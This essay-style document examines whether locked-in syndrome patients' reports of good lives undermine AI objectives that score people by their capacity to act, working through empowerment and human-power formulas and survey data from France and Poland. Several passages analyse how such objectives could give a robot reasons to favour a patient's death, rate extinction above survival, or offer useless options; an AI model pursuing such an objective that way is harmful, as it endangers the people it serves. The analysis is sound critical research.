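# Locked-in syndrome and the disability paradox as a test of value measures based on capacity to act

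## Locked-in syndrome, the disability paradox and objectives that count options

Locked-in syndrome is a neurological condition in which a person is awake and aware but paralysed in all four limbs and unable to speak. Most people with the condition can still communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Many of them say that their lives are good, which outsiders tend to find surprising. Their reports are a problem for a group of proposals in AI research under which an AI system would judge a person's situation by how many actions, outcomes or goals are open to that person. A locked-in person has almost none by that count. Either the count leaves out something that matters, or there is some reason to discount what these people say about themselves.

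### Causes, types and survival

The usual cause is damage to the front of the pons, the part of the brainstem through which the nerve fibres for voluntary movement run down to the body. This damage most often comes from a blocked artery or a haemorrhage. Head injury is another fairly common cause, and *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009) lists rarer ones such as tumours and infections. Thought and awareness survive because the upper brain is largely undamaged. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the motor nerves, can lead to the same state more slowly. People with ALS usually have years to prepare for the paralysis, whereas a stroke comes without warning.

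Clinicians distinguish three types of locked-in syndrome by which voluntary movements remain. In the classic type, the person can only blink and move their eyes up and down. In the incomplete type, they keep some other movement, perhaps in a finger or a toe. In the total type, they cannot move even their eyes. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* points out that doctors then need electroencephalography, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to establish that the patient is conscious. Any study that collects answers by eye movement therefore leaves out people with the total type. People can also change type. With intensive rehabilitation, many classic patients regain some control of the head, fingers or a foot, and some regain speech, so a group of "locked-in" respondents usually includes people with different degrees of movement.

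Locked-in syndrome is rare and easy to miss. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites a Dutch survey that found it in 0.7 per 10,000 nursing-home residents. Gosseries and colleagues describe a survey of 44 French patients in which diagnosis came an average of 78 days after the brain injury. In that survey, a relative was more than twice as likely as the treating doctor to be the first to notice that the patient was conscious.

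Researchers disagree somewhat about how intact the mind remains in locked-in syndrome. Gosseries and colleagues report that most case studies found no significant cognitive impairment a year or more after the injury. Voity and colleagues conclude more cautiously that comprehension and short-term memory generally recover, but many patients still have some difficulty with working memory, mental calculation or complex sentences. These difficulties do little to stop a person from knowing whether their life is going well, but they are a reason to keep questions about it simple.

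In an old review of 139 cases of locked-in syndrome, which Gosseries and colleagues summarise, 76% of the patients with a vascular cause died, and 87% of all the deaths came within four months. Patients who survive that period do much better. Doble and colleagues (2003), in *Impairment, activity, participation, life satisfaction, and survival in persons with locked-in syndrome*, followed 29 people whose condition had stabilised and found 83% survival at both five and ten years and 40% at twenty. Later reviews repeat these figures but differ on what "stable" means. Gosseries and colleagues take it as more than a year in the condition, while Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, give three years from onset. The percentages are rough, because each of the 29 people accounts for more than three percentage points,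 but they do show that someone can live in this state for decades.

### Spelling with an eyelid

Communication starts with a code for yes and no. One blink may mean yes and two no, or a look up may mean yes and a look down no. Conventions vary (Voity and colleagues give an example in which one blink means *no*), so everyone around the patient has to use the same one. With a yes/no code, the patient can only answer questions somebody else has thought to ask.

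To say anything else, the patient spells it out. A helper recites the alphabet, writes down the letter at which the patient blinks, and starts again. Putting the most common letters first speeds this up. The English order that Gosseries and colleagues give begins E, T, A, O, I, N, S, R and ends with J, Q, Z. To spell "water" in that order, the helper speaks 32 letters (18 to reach W, 3 for A, 2 for T, 1 for E and 8 for R), compared with 67 in alphabetical order. The helper can also guess the whole word after W, A and T, and the patient can confirm it with one blink. Psychiatric Times describes a two-step version in which the letters are divided into one block of vowels and three of consonants. The patient blinks first for the block and then for the letter. If the consonant blocks are equal, the helper can reach any letter in at most eleven calls, up to four for the block and seven for the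 letter.

After a stroke in 1995, Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor-in-chief of the French magazine *Elle*, could communicate only by blinking his left eyelid. He wrote a book by composing each passage in his head and then dictating it letter by letter. *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes blinking and alphabet boards as slow, tiring and heavily dependent on the caregiver's interpretation. This dependence also matters for research, because the person who reads out a survey question and records the blink may be the same person who feeds and washes the respondent.

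### The disability paradox and the words for a good life

The disability paradox is the finding that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life although outsiders expect a poor one. The phrase comes from a 1999 interview study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger. The paradox compares people's ratings of their own lives with what others suppose those ratings would be, so it does not imply that disability does no harm, or that disabled people on average rate their lives as highly as everyone else does. Some writers reject the name. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, mention the view that researchers should take disabled people's answers at face value even when they mean "good, given the circumstances". On that view there is no paradox, and only the outsiders' expectations need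 explaining.

Much of the confusion here comes from treating different concepts as one. Philosophers use *well-being* to mean how well a life is going for the person living it, while psychologists often use it for something narrower, such as positive feeling. *Life satisfaction* is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. The Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA) measures something similar by asking people to rate their present state on a scale from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best.

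*Health-related quality of life* differs from global ratings like ACSA, and Yoshiki and colleagues sensibly keep the two apart. One standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A fully paralysed person will score about as badly as possible on the first three items, whatever he or she thinks of life as a whole. Much of the EQ-5D is in effect a list of what a person can or cannot do, so its scores agree with a count of options partly because both measure the same thing. A low EQ-5D score is therefore poor evidence that counting options measures well-being correctly.

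Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well, which affects how much weight to give a person's report of being content. Hedonists hold that only good and bad experiences ultimately count. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want, or would want under ideal conditions. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, achievement and close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) gives self-reports considerable weight on the hedonist and desire-fulfilment theories, but cautions that people can be wrong about whether their desires have been met. An objective-list theorist can accept that a person's report is accurate and still think the life lacks something good.

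The difficulty is then deciding what goes on the list. Martha Nussbaum's list of valuable capabilities once included using all five senses, which would have meant that no blind or deaf person could flourish. She later reworded the item to being able to use the senses at all.

### Why count options?

A capacity-based measure scores a person's situation by what the person could do or bring about, without asking how the person rates it. An AI system would calculate the score from a model of the world, by estimating what could happen next given the actions available to the person, and how much of it the person controls. An early version is empowerment, the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into future states of the world. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, find empowerment too loosely connected to achieving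 anything and propose a measure of goal-attainment power instead. It takes a wide set of conditions that a human might want, estimates how reliably the person could bring about each one, and combines the results. All possible goals count equally, so one that the person desperately wants adds no more to the score than an equally reachable one that he or she has never thought about.

This indifference is deliberate. In the main rival approach, the assistance game, the AI starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes a true set of preferences that the system can identify, whereas people's goals change and their behaviour does not fully reveal them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper, likewise gives the robot no external reward and has it deal with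 people who have many possible and changing goals. The robot in the 2026 paper still needs to know how people would behave *if* they had a given goal, and what causes what in the world, but not which goals they have.

Heitzig and Potham also expect safety benefits, arguing that an AI system that tries to preserve human power would tend to follow instructions, accept correction and ask before doing anything irreversible. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges welfare by what people are able to do and be. Their working hypothesis is that a system with no information about people's actual goals could be useful as well as safe. So far the support for this hypothesis is mathematical, from axioms and small worked models.

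Locked-in people who can only blink can still answer questions about what they want. This weakens the case for a score that skips learning their preferences, even though they give an AI very little other behaviour to learn from.

### Three uses of the measure, and what would count against each

In most lives, capacity to act and well-being rise and fall together. Prison and severe illness narrow what people can do and tend to make them unhappy, so such cases cannot show whether a measure of capacity also measures well-being. Locked-in syndrome separates the two about as far as possible. Capacity falls almost to nothing, sometimes within a day, while the person stays conscious and can usually still report how their life is going. How much these reports would prove about a measure depends on its purpose.

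The boldest use of a capacity measure is as an account of well-being itself, on which being better off just *is* being able to bring about more. This account allows no exceptions, so a modest number of people with almost no capacity whose lives really do go well would refute it. Most of the argument will be over whether their lives really do go well. A hedonist would accept sincere and lasting reports of good experience, but a defender of the account will say that such reports only show people getting used to less. To persuade that defender, the reports would have to hold up over years and without a helper's influence, and the people giving them would also have to have things that an objective-list theorist recognises as good, such as close relationships or worthwhile work.

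A weaker claim is that capacity is a proxy that usually tracks well-being. Exceptions don't refute this claim, and locked-in syndrome is so rare that the proxy could be wrong in every case without much affecting its average accuracy. A systematic error would be more damaging. If locked-in people with more remaining movement rated their lives no higher than those with less, or if people's ratings recovered over the years while their capacity stayed very low, the capacity score would be badly wrong, always in the same direction, for a group that anyone can identify in advance. It would then be hard to believe that the error didn't also affect far more common disabilities. However, if regaining speech reliably raised people's ratings, that would be evidence that at least some capacities track something real.

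A locked-in person's low score need not lead to neglect. Heitzig and Potham's total gives the most weight to the people with the least power, so a system that followed it would have a strong reason to help that person. The score becomes dangerous if someone treats it as the value of the person's life, for instance when deciding whom to rescue.

The remaining use is as a safeguard, with no claim to measure well-being. The idea is that an AI should not take away what people are able to do, even if they would come to terms with the loss. Heitzig and Potham mention one such safeguard, a constraint that long-term human power may not fall below its starting level while the system pursues some other aim. They warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy, and they do not analyse it. Their main proposal, which maximises power in order to promote "wellbeing and safety", seems to treat power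 partly as a proxy and partly as a safeguard.

High ratings from locked-in people do not count against a safeguard on capacity and, if anything, strengthen the case for one, because a system guided only by people's own assessments could disable somebody, wait for the person to adapt, and record little lasting harm. Evidence that protecting capacity fails people by their own standards would count against it. For example, locked-in people might care far more about one channel of communication than about any number of other options, and a safeguard that let gains elsewhere make up for losing that channel would protect the wrong thing. A patient who understands the prognosis might also, after long thought, refuse a ventilator. The refusal ends every option the patient has, so a rule against any fall in capacity would oppose it however settled the decision was.

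## How an option-counting objective scores a locked-in person

The two main formulas for measuring capacity to act both give 1 bit to a patient who can only answer yes or no, and 10 bits to someone who can reliably bring about any of 1,024 different outcomes. Their scores differ when signals fail or people make mistakes. Both formulas also depend on modelling decisions, such as how far ahead to look and whether a caregiver's help counts, which can put the same patient's score anywhere between 0 and 10 bits.

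### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

The older formula comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005). They treat a person's body and surroundings as a communication line. The person's actions are the message sent, whatever the person later perceives is the message received, and the world in between may garble it. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, the most information it can carry:

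Empowerment = max over p(a) of MI(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting now, S is what the person's senses register n steps later, and p(a) is the probability of choosing the particular sequence a. MI stands for mutual information, the number of bits that the later perception reveals, on average, about which actions the person chose:

MI(A; S) = Σ p(a) · p(s|a) · log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

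The sum runs over every combination of an action sequence a and a perception s. The term p(s|a) is the probability of perceiving s after doing a, and p(s) is the overall probability of perceiving s. "Max" means taking the highest result across every possible mixture of actions. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how much information a person's actions could carry, although real people don't choose their actions to reach that limit.

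When every action has a certain and distinct result, this reduces to counting outcomes. N outcomes give log₂ N bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes. A person who can reliably bring about any of 1,024 outcomes has 10 bits, while a locked-in patient with one perfectly understood yes-no signal has 1 bit. If the same patient gets a board of 32 items and a caregiver who always carries out the choice, the score rises to 5 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility and not of actual reward, so a patient who never uses the board still scores 5 bits.

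If the caregiver misreads a yes-no signal 10% of the time, the signal's capacity falls from 1 bit to 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.53 bits. It falls this far because nobody can tell which answers are wrong. If the caregiver instead missed one blink in ten and knew each time, the capacity would be 0.9 bits.

A signal that is always misread carries as much information as one that is always read correctly. Suppose a new nurse takes one blink for yes when the patient uses it for no. The patient gets the opposite of every request, but predictably, so the line still carries its full 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this for a related quantity, the information that events reveal about which goal a person was pursuing. Swapping the results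 around leaves that information unchanged, while the person's chance of attaining any goal can drop to zero.

They also show that a robot maximising empowerment could choose badly. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three moves. The robot can offer a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each move the person may flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes eight options a move and 9 bits in total. The robot can instead freeze the switches and let the person reach any of the four goals for certain, but this gives only about 3.7 bits. The empowerment-maximising robot therefore hands over the switches, which for a patient would be like getting a panel of coloured lights instead of a call button.

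### From single goals to a person's score

Heitzig and Potham avoid this by starting from goals, each of which they represent as the set of states of the world in which it holds. For each goal g and present state s they define a capability C, which always lies between 0 and 1:

- C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s.
- C(s, g) = 0 if g doesn't hold and s is a final state, with nothing after it.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γₕ × the expected value of C(s′, g), where s′ is the next state.

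A goal's capability, calculated backwards from the end, is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, reduced for delay. The parameter γₕ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the reduction. If γₕ is 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in five steps has a capability of about 0.95. The expected value depends on a model of what the person would do given that goal, what everyone else would do, and how the robot behaves. The model can allow for people who are confused, tired or bad at planning.

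The next step combines the capabilities into individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1, so a goal reached only some of the time counts for less than its probability of success. For example, an overstretched caregiver might carry out choices from the 32-item board only half the time. If ζ were 1, the 32 goals would count the same as 16 certain ones, and I would be 4 bits. With ζ = 2, each goal counts for a quarter, the sum is 8, and I is 3 bits.

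Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly for reasons of symmetry. If one of the 32 things happened at random whatever the patient chose, the score would be −5 bits, mirroring the 5 bits for full control. In their complete set-up the score can't fall below zero, because they require every state of the world, including the present one, to satisfy some possible goal. Counting the goal that the present state satisfies would raise the half-reliable board from 3 bits to 3.17 and a perfect yes-no signal from 1 bit to 1.58. They leave that goal out of their own example about menus, and the figures are easier to follow without it.

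| What the person can do | Empowerment | Individual power I (ζ = 2, no delay) |
|---|---|---|
| Bring about any of 1,024 outcomes reliably | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Choose from 32 items, and the caregiver always acts | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| Choose from 32 items, and the caregiver acts half the time and otherwise does nothing | 2.5 bits | 3 bits |
| Give one yes-no signal that the caregiver always understands | 1 bit | 1 bit |
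| Give one yes-no signal that the caregiver misreads 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Give one yes-no signal that the nurse always reads backwards | 1 bit | minus infinity, or 0 if the present state counts as a goal |

In simple cases like these, the two measures rank people in much the same order, apart from the reversed signal. They agree less well in general. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations and compared their ranking by empowerment with their ranking by a quantity computed from individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The simulation left out switch boards and reversed signals, so the real agreement could be lower.

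Suppose two patients can each blink, have the same 32-item board and have equally reliable caregivers. One rates her life at +4 on the ACSA scale, close to the best she has known, and the other rates hers at −4. Both score 5 bits, because every possible goal counts equally, a requirement that Heitzig and Potham call neutrality. Their scores would be equal even if the board offered everything the happier patient wants and nothing the other wants. A patient's rating could affect her score only indirectly, for instance if misery made her worse at pursuing her goals and the behaviour model reflected this.

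Individual power also counts goals that come about without the person doing anything. A patient with total locked-in syndrome can't signal at all, but their afternoon might pass through eight distinguishable states, such as the nurse opening the curtains or the daughter arriving. If each state is a possible goal, the patient "attains" all eight. With γₕ close to 1, I comes to nearly 3 bits, whereas empowerment is zero. The score for I seems right if power means getting what one might want, but wrong if it means having a say. A good nursing home can therefore raise the score of someone who has no control over it.

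### Long menus and double-checking

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop at some point, because people make more mistakes with longer lists. In their model, a person is B times as likely to pick the intended item as any particular wrong one, so with k items the chance of picking correctly is B / (B + k − 1). If every item leads to a different goal, then

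I = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ [ B / (B + k − 1) ]

Adding items raises the first term and lowers the second. The best number of items is about (B − 1) / (ζ − 1), which is 32 when B = 33 and ζ = 2. The person then picks correctly 52% of the time and scores 3.09 bits, compared with 2.92 bits for 64 items. With 1,024 items, the success rate is about 3% and the score is exactly 0, so by this measure the person has no more power than someone with no options.

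This will seem plausible to anyone who has watched a helper recite a long list to a tired patient. The usual remedy is to split the choice into shorter steps, as two-step alphabet boards do, and this also raises the score under the formula. Two boards of 32 items used one after the other still distinguish 1,024 outcomes, and they give 6.2 bits if B stays at 33 for each board. Ten yes-no questions in a row give 9.1 bits. Both figures ignore delay, but at γₕ = 0.99 ten questions lose only about 0.3 bits to it.

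Heitzig and Potham also work out when the robot should ask for confirmation, which empowerment gives it no reason to do. Their example has two possible commands, a 10% error rate and γₕ = 0.99, which fits a yes-no signal that a caregiver sometimes misreads. Acting on a single signal gives each goal a capability of 0.89, and I is 0.67 bits. Asking "are you sure?" once, and starting again if the answers don't match, raises the capability to 0.96 and I to 0.89 bits. A second confirmation would lower the score slightly, because the extra delay would reduce it more than the extra certainty would raise it.

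### Why the patient comes before the visitor

The step from individuals to a group is the one that matters most for how the robot would treat disabled people. Present aggregate power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where the sum now runs over people. Each person adds a penalty that shrinks as his or her power grows. With the parameter ξ (xi) set to 1, the penalty is 1 for somebody at 0 bits, a half at 1 bit and roughly a thousandth at 10 bits.

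When the patient with 1 bit shares a room with a visitor who has 10, the penalties add up to 0.501 and P is 0.997 bits. If the robot gives the patient one more bit, for example by making two reliable yes-no answers possible instead of one, P rises to 1.994. If it gives the extra bit to the visitor, P rises by only 0.0014. The patient's second bit reduces the total penalty by as much as an eleventh bit for each of 512 visitors would. The robot therefore keeps prioritizing the patient as long as it can find some way to help them.

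A larger ξ would strengthen this priority. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* sets ξ at 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. At that value, taking someone from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit. The 2026 paper extends this to groups. If everybody has 1 bit, one person's loss of the last bit outweighs any gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people, which is seven people if ξ is 3. But with ξ = 1, raising two other people from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each is enough to justify taking away a patient's only signal.

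The robot then combines P over time and over possible futures into long-term power L:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of [ Σ γᵣᵘ · 2^(−η·P(u)) ]^ρ

u counts the steps from now. A lower γᵣ gives more weight to power in the near future. A higher η (eta) discourages the robot from letting power collapse at one time to reach a peak at another, and a higher ρ (rho) makes it avoid gambles. βᵣ sets how strongly the robot favours the actions with the best L. Heitzig and Potham want βᵣ to be finite because they expect their metric to leave out some important aspects of power and worry about what a robot would do if it fully maximised it.

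### Choices that change the result

Much of a locked-in person's score depends on decisions that the modeller makes before any of these formulas apply.

The time horizon most affects the scores of people who communicate slowly. In Klyubin and colleagues' formula, it is the number of steps, n. If n is too small for the patient to give even one answer, empowerment is zero. If n allows ten yes-no answers, and somebody is ready to carry out any of 1,024 requests, the same patient has 10 bits. The visitor could also do more in the longer period, so the patient would still score lower. In Heitzig and Potham's version, γₕ has a similar effect. If a caregiver reads out the board's 32 items one per step and always carries out the choice, the board is worth 4.5 bits when γₕ is 0.99 but only 2.1 when it is 0.9.

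The modeller also has to decide which differences count as different outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future state matter. For locked-in people, the score depends heavily on whether text counts. A patient who can dictate three letters of the alphabet can produce 17,576 different strings, or about 14 bits, compared with the visitor's 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits. But if the sensor registers only the positions of objects in the room, even dictating a book adds nothing to the score. Individual power has the same weakness. Replacing "music" on the 32-item board with 33 separate songs raises the score from 5 bits to 6. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others, which would distort the score or let someone manipulate it. They suggest making every state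 of the world model a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

Both measures also count help from other people. Klyubin and colleagues treat everything between action and perception as part of the channel, so a caregiver who responds to a blink is as much a part of it as a muscle would be. Heitzig and Potham include other people's behaviour, averaged over all the goals those people might have. In a model where nurses follow a strong norm of answering patients, the board is worth its full 5 bits. It is worth much less in a model where a nurse is just as likely to be pursuing some unrelated aim, and it may be worth nothing at night, when nobody is in the room. Neither formula deducts anything for dependence itself. A caregiver and a machine that are equally reliable and fast give the patient the same score, although the caregiver could one day refuse.

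The patient's beliefs may matter as well. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control someone could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control they believe they have. A patient who doesn't know that an eye tracker has been switched on gains only objective empowerment from it. Individual power falls somewhere in between, since it uses the real effects of actions but takes the actions from a model of how the person would behave given their beliefs, including mistaken ones.

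It is harder to say whether mental states count as outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the person perceives. They point out that you may be able to make a particular neuron fire, but if only a neurosurgeon can see it, you will never know you have this control. But they also allow memory at the receiving end of the channel. If the modeller treated a decision to recall something as an action, a fully paralysed person could put a great deal of information into his or her own memory, and the score would no longer be near zero. Heitzig and Potham define goals as conditions of the world and leave open whether the world includes a person's thoughts.

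Suppose everyone can recall any of 1,024 memories at will. If a goal can combine a memory with an outside event, the patient rises from 1 bit to 11 and the visitor from 10 bits to 20, so the gap is still 9 bits. If memories are simply added to the list of goals as separate items, the patient has just over 10 bits and the visitor 11, and most of the gap disappears. The axioms don't determine which list is correct. A philosopher who thinks that control over one's own mind is valuable in itself would have an obvious reason to include memories.

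The last choice is how to score death. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the lowest score, 0, to an agent with no influence on anything it can perceive, and treat vanishing empowerment as "equivalent to the agent's death". This does no harm when the agent is a robot or a simulated bacterium, but it gives a conscious patient with total locked-in syndrome the same score as a corpse, unless the modeller has counted memory.

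Heitzig and Potham don't say how to score a person who has died, and the wrong choice makes their formula for P give alarming results. If the patient dies and stays in the sum with 0 bits, P for the patient and the visitor falls from about 1 to about 0, so the robot has a reason to prevent the death. If the patient drops out of the sum, P rises to 10, and the robot has a much stronger reason to favour the death. This follows from Heitzig and Potham's axiom that adding an all-powerful person to the group must leave P unchanged. The axiom has a good purpose, which is to keep attention on people with little power, but it also means that removing somebody has the same effect on P as giving that person unlimited power.

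Similarly, each further time step adds a positive term to the sum inside L and so lowers L. A model in which the calculation stopped when everybody died would therefore rate extinction above survival. For the objective to make sense, the dead have to stay in the model with little or no power. Heitzig and Potham warn that population ethics and the question of who counts as human will raise problems in very large settings, but with this formula such problems arise with only two people in a room.

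### The case for scoring people this way

The idea still has a reasonable motivation. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to avoid designing a new utility function for every creature and task, so they looked for what the existing ones had in common. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and each gain gives them more possible actions. The researchers also mention the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players saw the value of keeping many moves available.

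Salge and colleagues note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned. They treat empowerment as a proxy for being prepared, and being prepared as a proxy for an organism's future survival and reproduction. Neither step includes how a life feels to the person living it. They do predict, however, that if human judgement relies on something like empowerment, the situations people call preferable should tend to be highly empowered ones. They add that none of the work so far is conclusive.

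There is a little direct evidence about feelings. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. It also cites the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which holds that being stuck in situations where one's actions have no effect, or only random effects, can damage mental health. This is a fair reason to expect that losing control hurts, but frustration during an experimental task is much weaker evidence of how somebody will feel after ten years of paralysis.

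Option-counting objectives appeal to robot designers because they require little prior knowledge. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, present simple scenarios in which empowerment guides a robot to protect its human partner and respond to what the partner does, without any explicit understanding of human language or conventions. That would be useful with a patient who can't speak and hasn't yet agreed on a blinking code with anyone. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a list of goals that people in general might have, but a designer could get this from large language models without collecting data on the individual. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to improve its communication with the people it serves, since it can only ask for confirmation or make promises if they understand each other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig,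 are more cautious and don't claim that any of the measures they compare would be a safe objective by itself.

The most ambitious argument is in Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence. Cannell argues that as agents plan further ahead, the best plans for different goals become more alike, until nearly all begin by gaining power over the future. A system that maximises your empowerment now would then do almost exactly what a system with perfect knowledge of your long-term values would do, so it wouldn't need to learn those values and couldn't lock in a mistaken version of them. Cannell adds that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change.

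The "almost" in the title covers the short term. A critic in the discussion below the essay objected that such a system would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell largely accepts this and proposes either matching the system's discount rate to a human one or using learned human values for the near future. This concession matters more for some people than for others. Cannell opens by asking what the reader would like to become in a thousand subjective years, and it is reasonable to assume that almost everyone wants more options over such a long period. But a locked-in patient who wants to see her grandson this afternoon has a short-term goal, as do most people most of the time.

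Even if Cannell is right about long-term plans, convergence implies only that more power would be a means for a patient to get whatever she goes on to want. It doesn't imply that a patient with 1 bit is badly off, because she may already have most of what she wants, and it gives no way to compare her life with the visitor's. So a high rating from such a patient doesn't contradict Cannell. A patient who turned down a larger, equally reliable board that would burden no one would be closer to a counterexample.

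## Surveys of locked-in patients

In January 2008, Bruno and colleagues sent 168 members of the French association for locked-in syndrome a questionnaire about their well-being and daily life. Patients filled it in with help from a relative or carer. Ninety-one people replied, but 21 did not rate their well-being and another five skipped the questions about daily life, so the analysis covers 65. All 65 had lived with the condition for more than a year after a brainstem stroke, with a median of eight years, and about two-thirds lived at home.

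Forty-seven of the 65 patients (72%) rated their lives at 0 or higher on the ACSA scale, and 18 (28%) rated them below 0. Bruno and colleagues call the first group happy and the second unhappy. The median rating in the happy group was +3. In the unhappy group it was −4, nearly as bad as the worst period of their lives.

Half of the sample reported severe restrictions on an index of return to normal living, and only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Even if everyone in that 21% was happy, at least about 33 of the 47 happy people did not spend most of the day on such activities. An objective-list theorist could count this as a lack, but most objective lists also include personal relationships, and 82% of the sample were comfortable with theirs.

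When Bruno and colleagues analysed the possible causes together, happiness was associated with a longer time in the condition, less anxiety and the recovery of some speech. They detected no association with income, education, religion or having a partner. They also found none with the physical and functional variables they tested, apart from speech, but with only 18 unhappy people the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. A capacity-based measure would predict an association with movement as well as speech.

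Together, the variables explained 38% of the variation in ratings. Bruno and colleagues suggest that personality, which they did not measure, may account for some of the rest. Yoshiki and colleagues, who reviewed this and 12 other studies, list 54% of the French sample as moderately anxious and 13% as extremely anxious. Many of the patients who counted as happy must therefore also have been anxious.

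### What an ACSA score means

The physician Jan Bernheim devised ACSA to find out how his cancer patients really felt. According to Møller, Bernheim liked to use a joke to explain the problem with asking "how are you?" A man answers "good", his friend asks him to say a little more, in two words, and the man answers "not good".

Ill people may also judge their lives against those of other ill people, or against what they have come to expect. This is a form of response shift, in which people's ratings change after illness because their standards, priorities or idea of quality of life have changed. ACSA is meant to keep the standard fixed by having people first recall their own best and worst periods. In the French survey, +5 stood for the best period before the stroke, so a patient who gave +3 was supposed to be comparing the present with life as an able-bodied person.

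Some evidence suggests that this works. According to Bates (2012), Bernheim, Hofmans and colleagues (2006) found in *The Potential of Anamnestic Comparative Self Assessment (ACSA) to Reduce Bias* that ACSA ratings changed more than ordinary life-satisfaction ratings when patients with end-stage liver disease received a transplant. *Coping as a resource to allow for psychosocial adjustment in fatal disease* (2024) gives correlations of 0.43 to 0.67 between ACSA and conventional happiness questions, so the two kinds of question overlap but often rank people differently.

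A score of 0 means halfway between the person's worst and best memories, as the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Well-being scaled by personal memory* explains, so it doesn't mean that a life is neither good nor bad. Counting it as happy is generous. But the median of the 47 happy ratings was +3, so at least 24 people chose +3 or higher, and the zeros can't account for the whole result. For comparison, the World Database of Happiness gives an average of 6.2 for this question, apparently after conversion to a scale from 0 to 10, which would be about +1.2 on the original scale.

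A less obvious weakness of ACSA is that the illness itself can become a patient's worst memory, which raises the score for their present life. Suppose we could measure how good any period was on a scale from 0 to 100. A woman's best years were an 80, her worst a 40, and her present life is a 50, so her ACSA score should be −2.5. But if her first weeks in intensive care were a 10, they become her new worst period, and the same present life scores +0.7. The French survey allowed this, because −5 stood for the worst period ever, including the time since the stroke.

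Memory can also lower the score. Bruno and colleagues cite evidence that paraplegic people remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs, and an idealised past would make the present look worse by comparison. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger in locked-in people. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, cites research suggesting that differences in how patients use rating scales can't be the main reason they rate their lives higher than healthy people expect.

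### How paralysed was the French sample?

Many respondents were much less locked in than the name of the condition suggests. By the time of the survey, 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some limb movement. Yoshiki and colleagues report that 19% could say words and 36% could say sentences. Someone who can speak in sentences can ask an attentive carer for almost anything, so a formula that counts options, including those available with the carer's help, could give that person a fairly high score. Their happiness would then not be evidence against the formula.

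The published totals give a minimum for how many happy people were more severely paralysed. About 29 of the 65 people had no speech, so even if all 18 unhappy people were among them, about 11 happy people could not speak. Only about 20 people had recovered no limb movement, so the same calculation gives a minimum of one or two happy people. If limb movement had no bearing on happiness, the number would be nearer 14, but the survey doesn't rule out the minimum.

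### Nineteen patients in Poland

Advanced ALS is a better test of very low capacity, because people with ALS don't usually regain movement as stroke patients do. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 locked-in ALS patients at home in Poland. A patient organisation had emailed the caregivers of 103 people, and 25 responded. Six of the 25 patients were not interviewed: one died, one had a serious infection, two could not communicate and two were ineligible.

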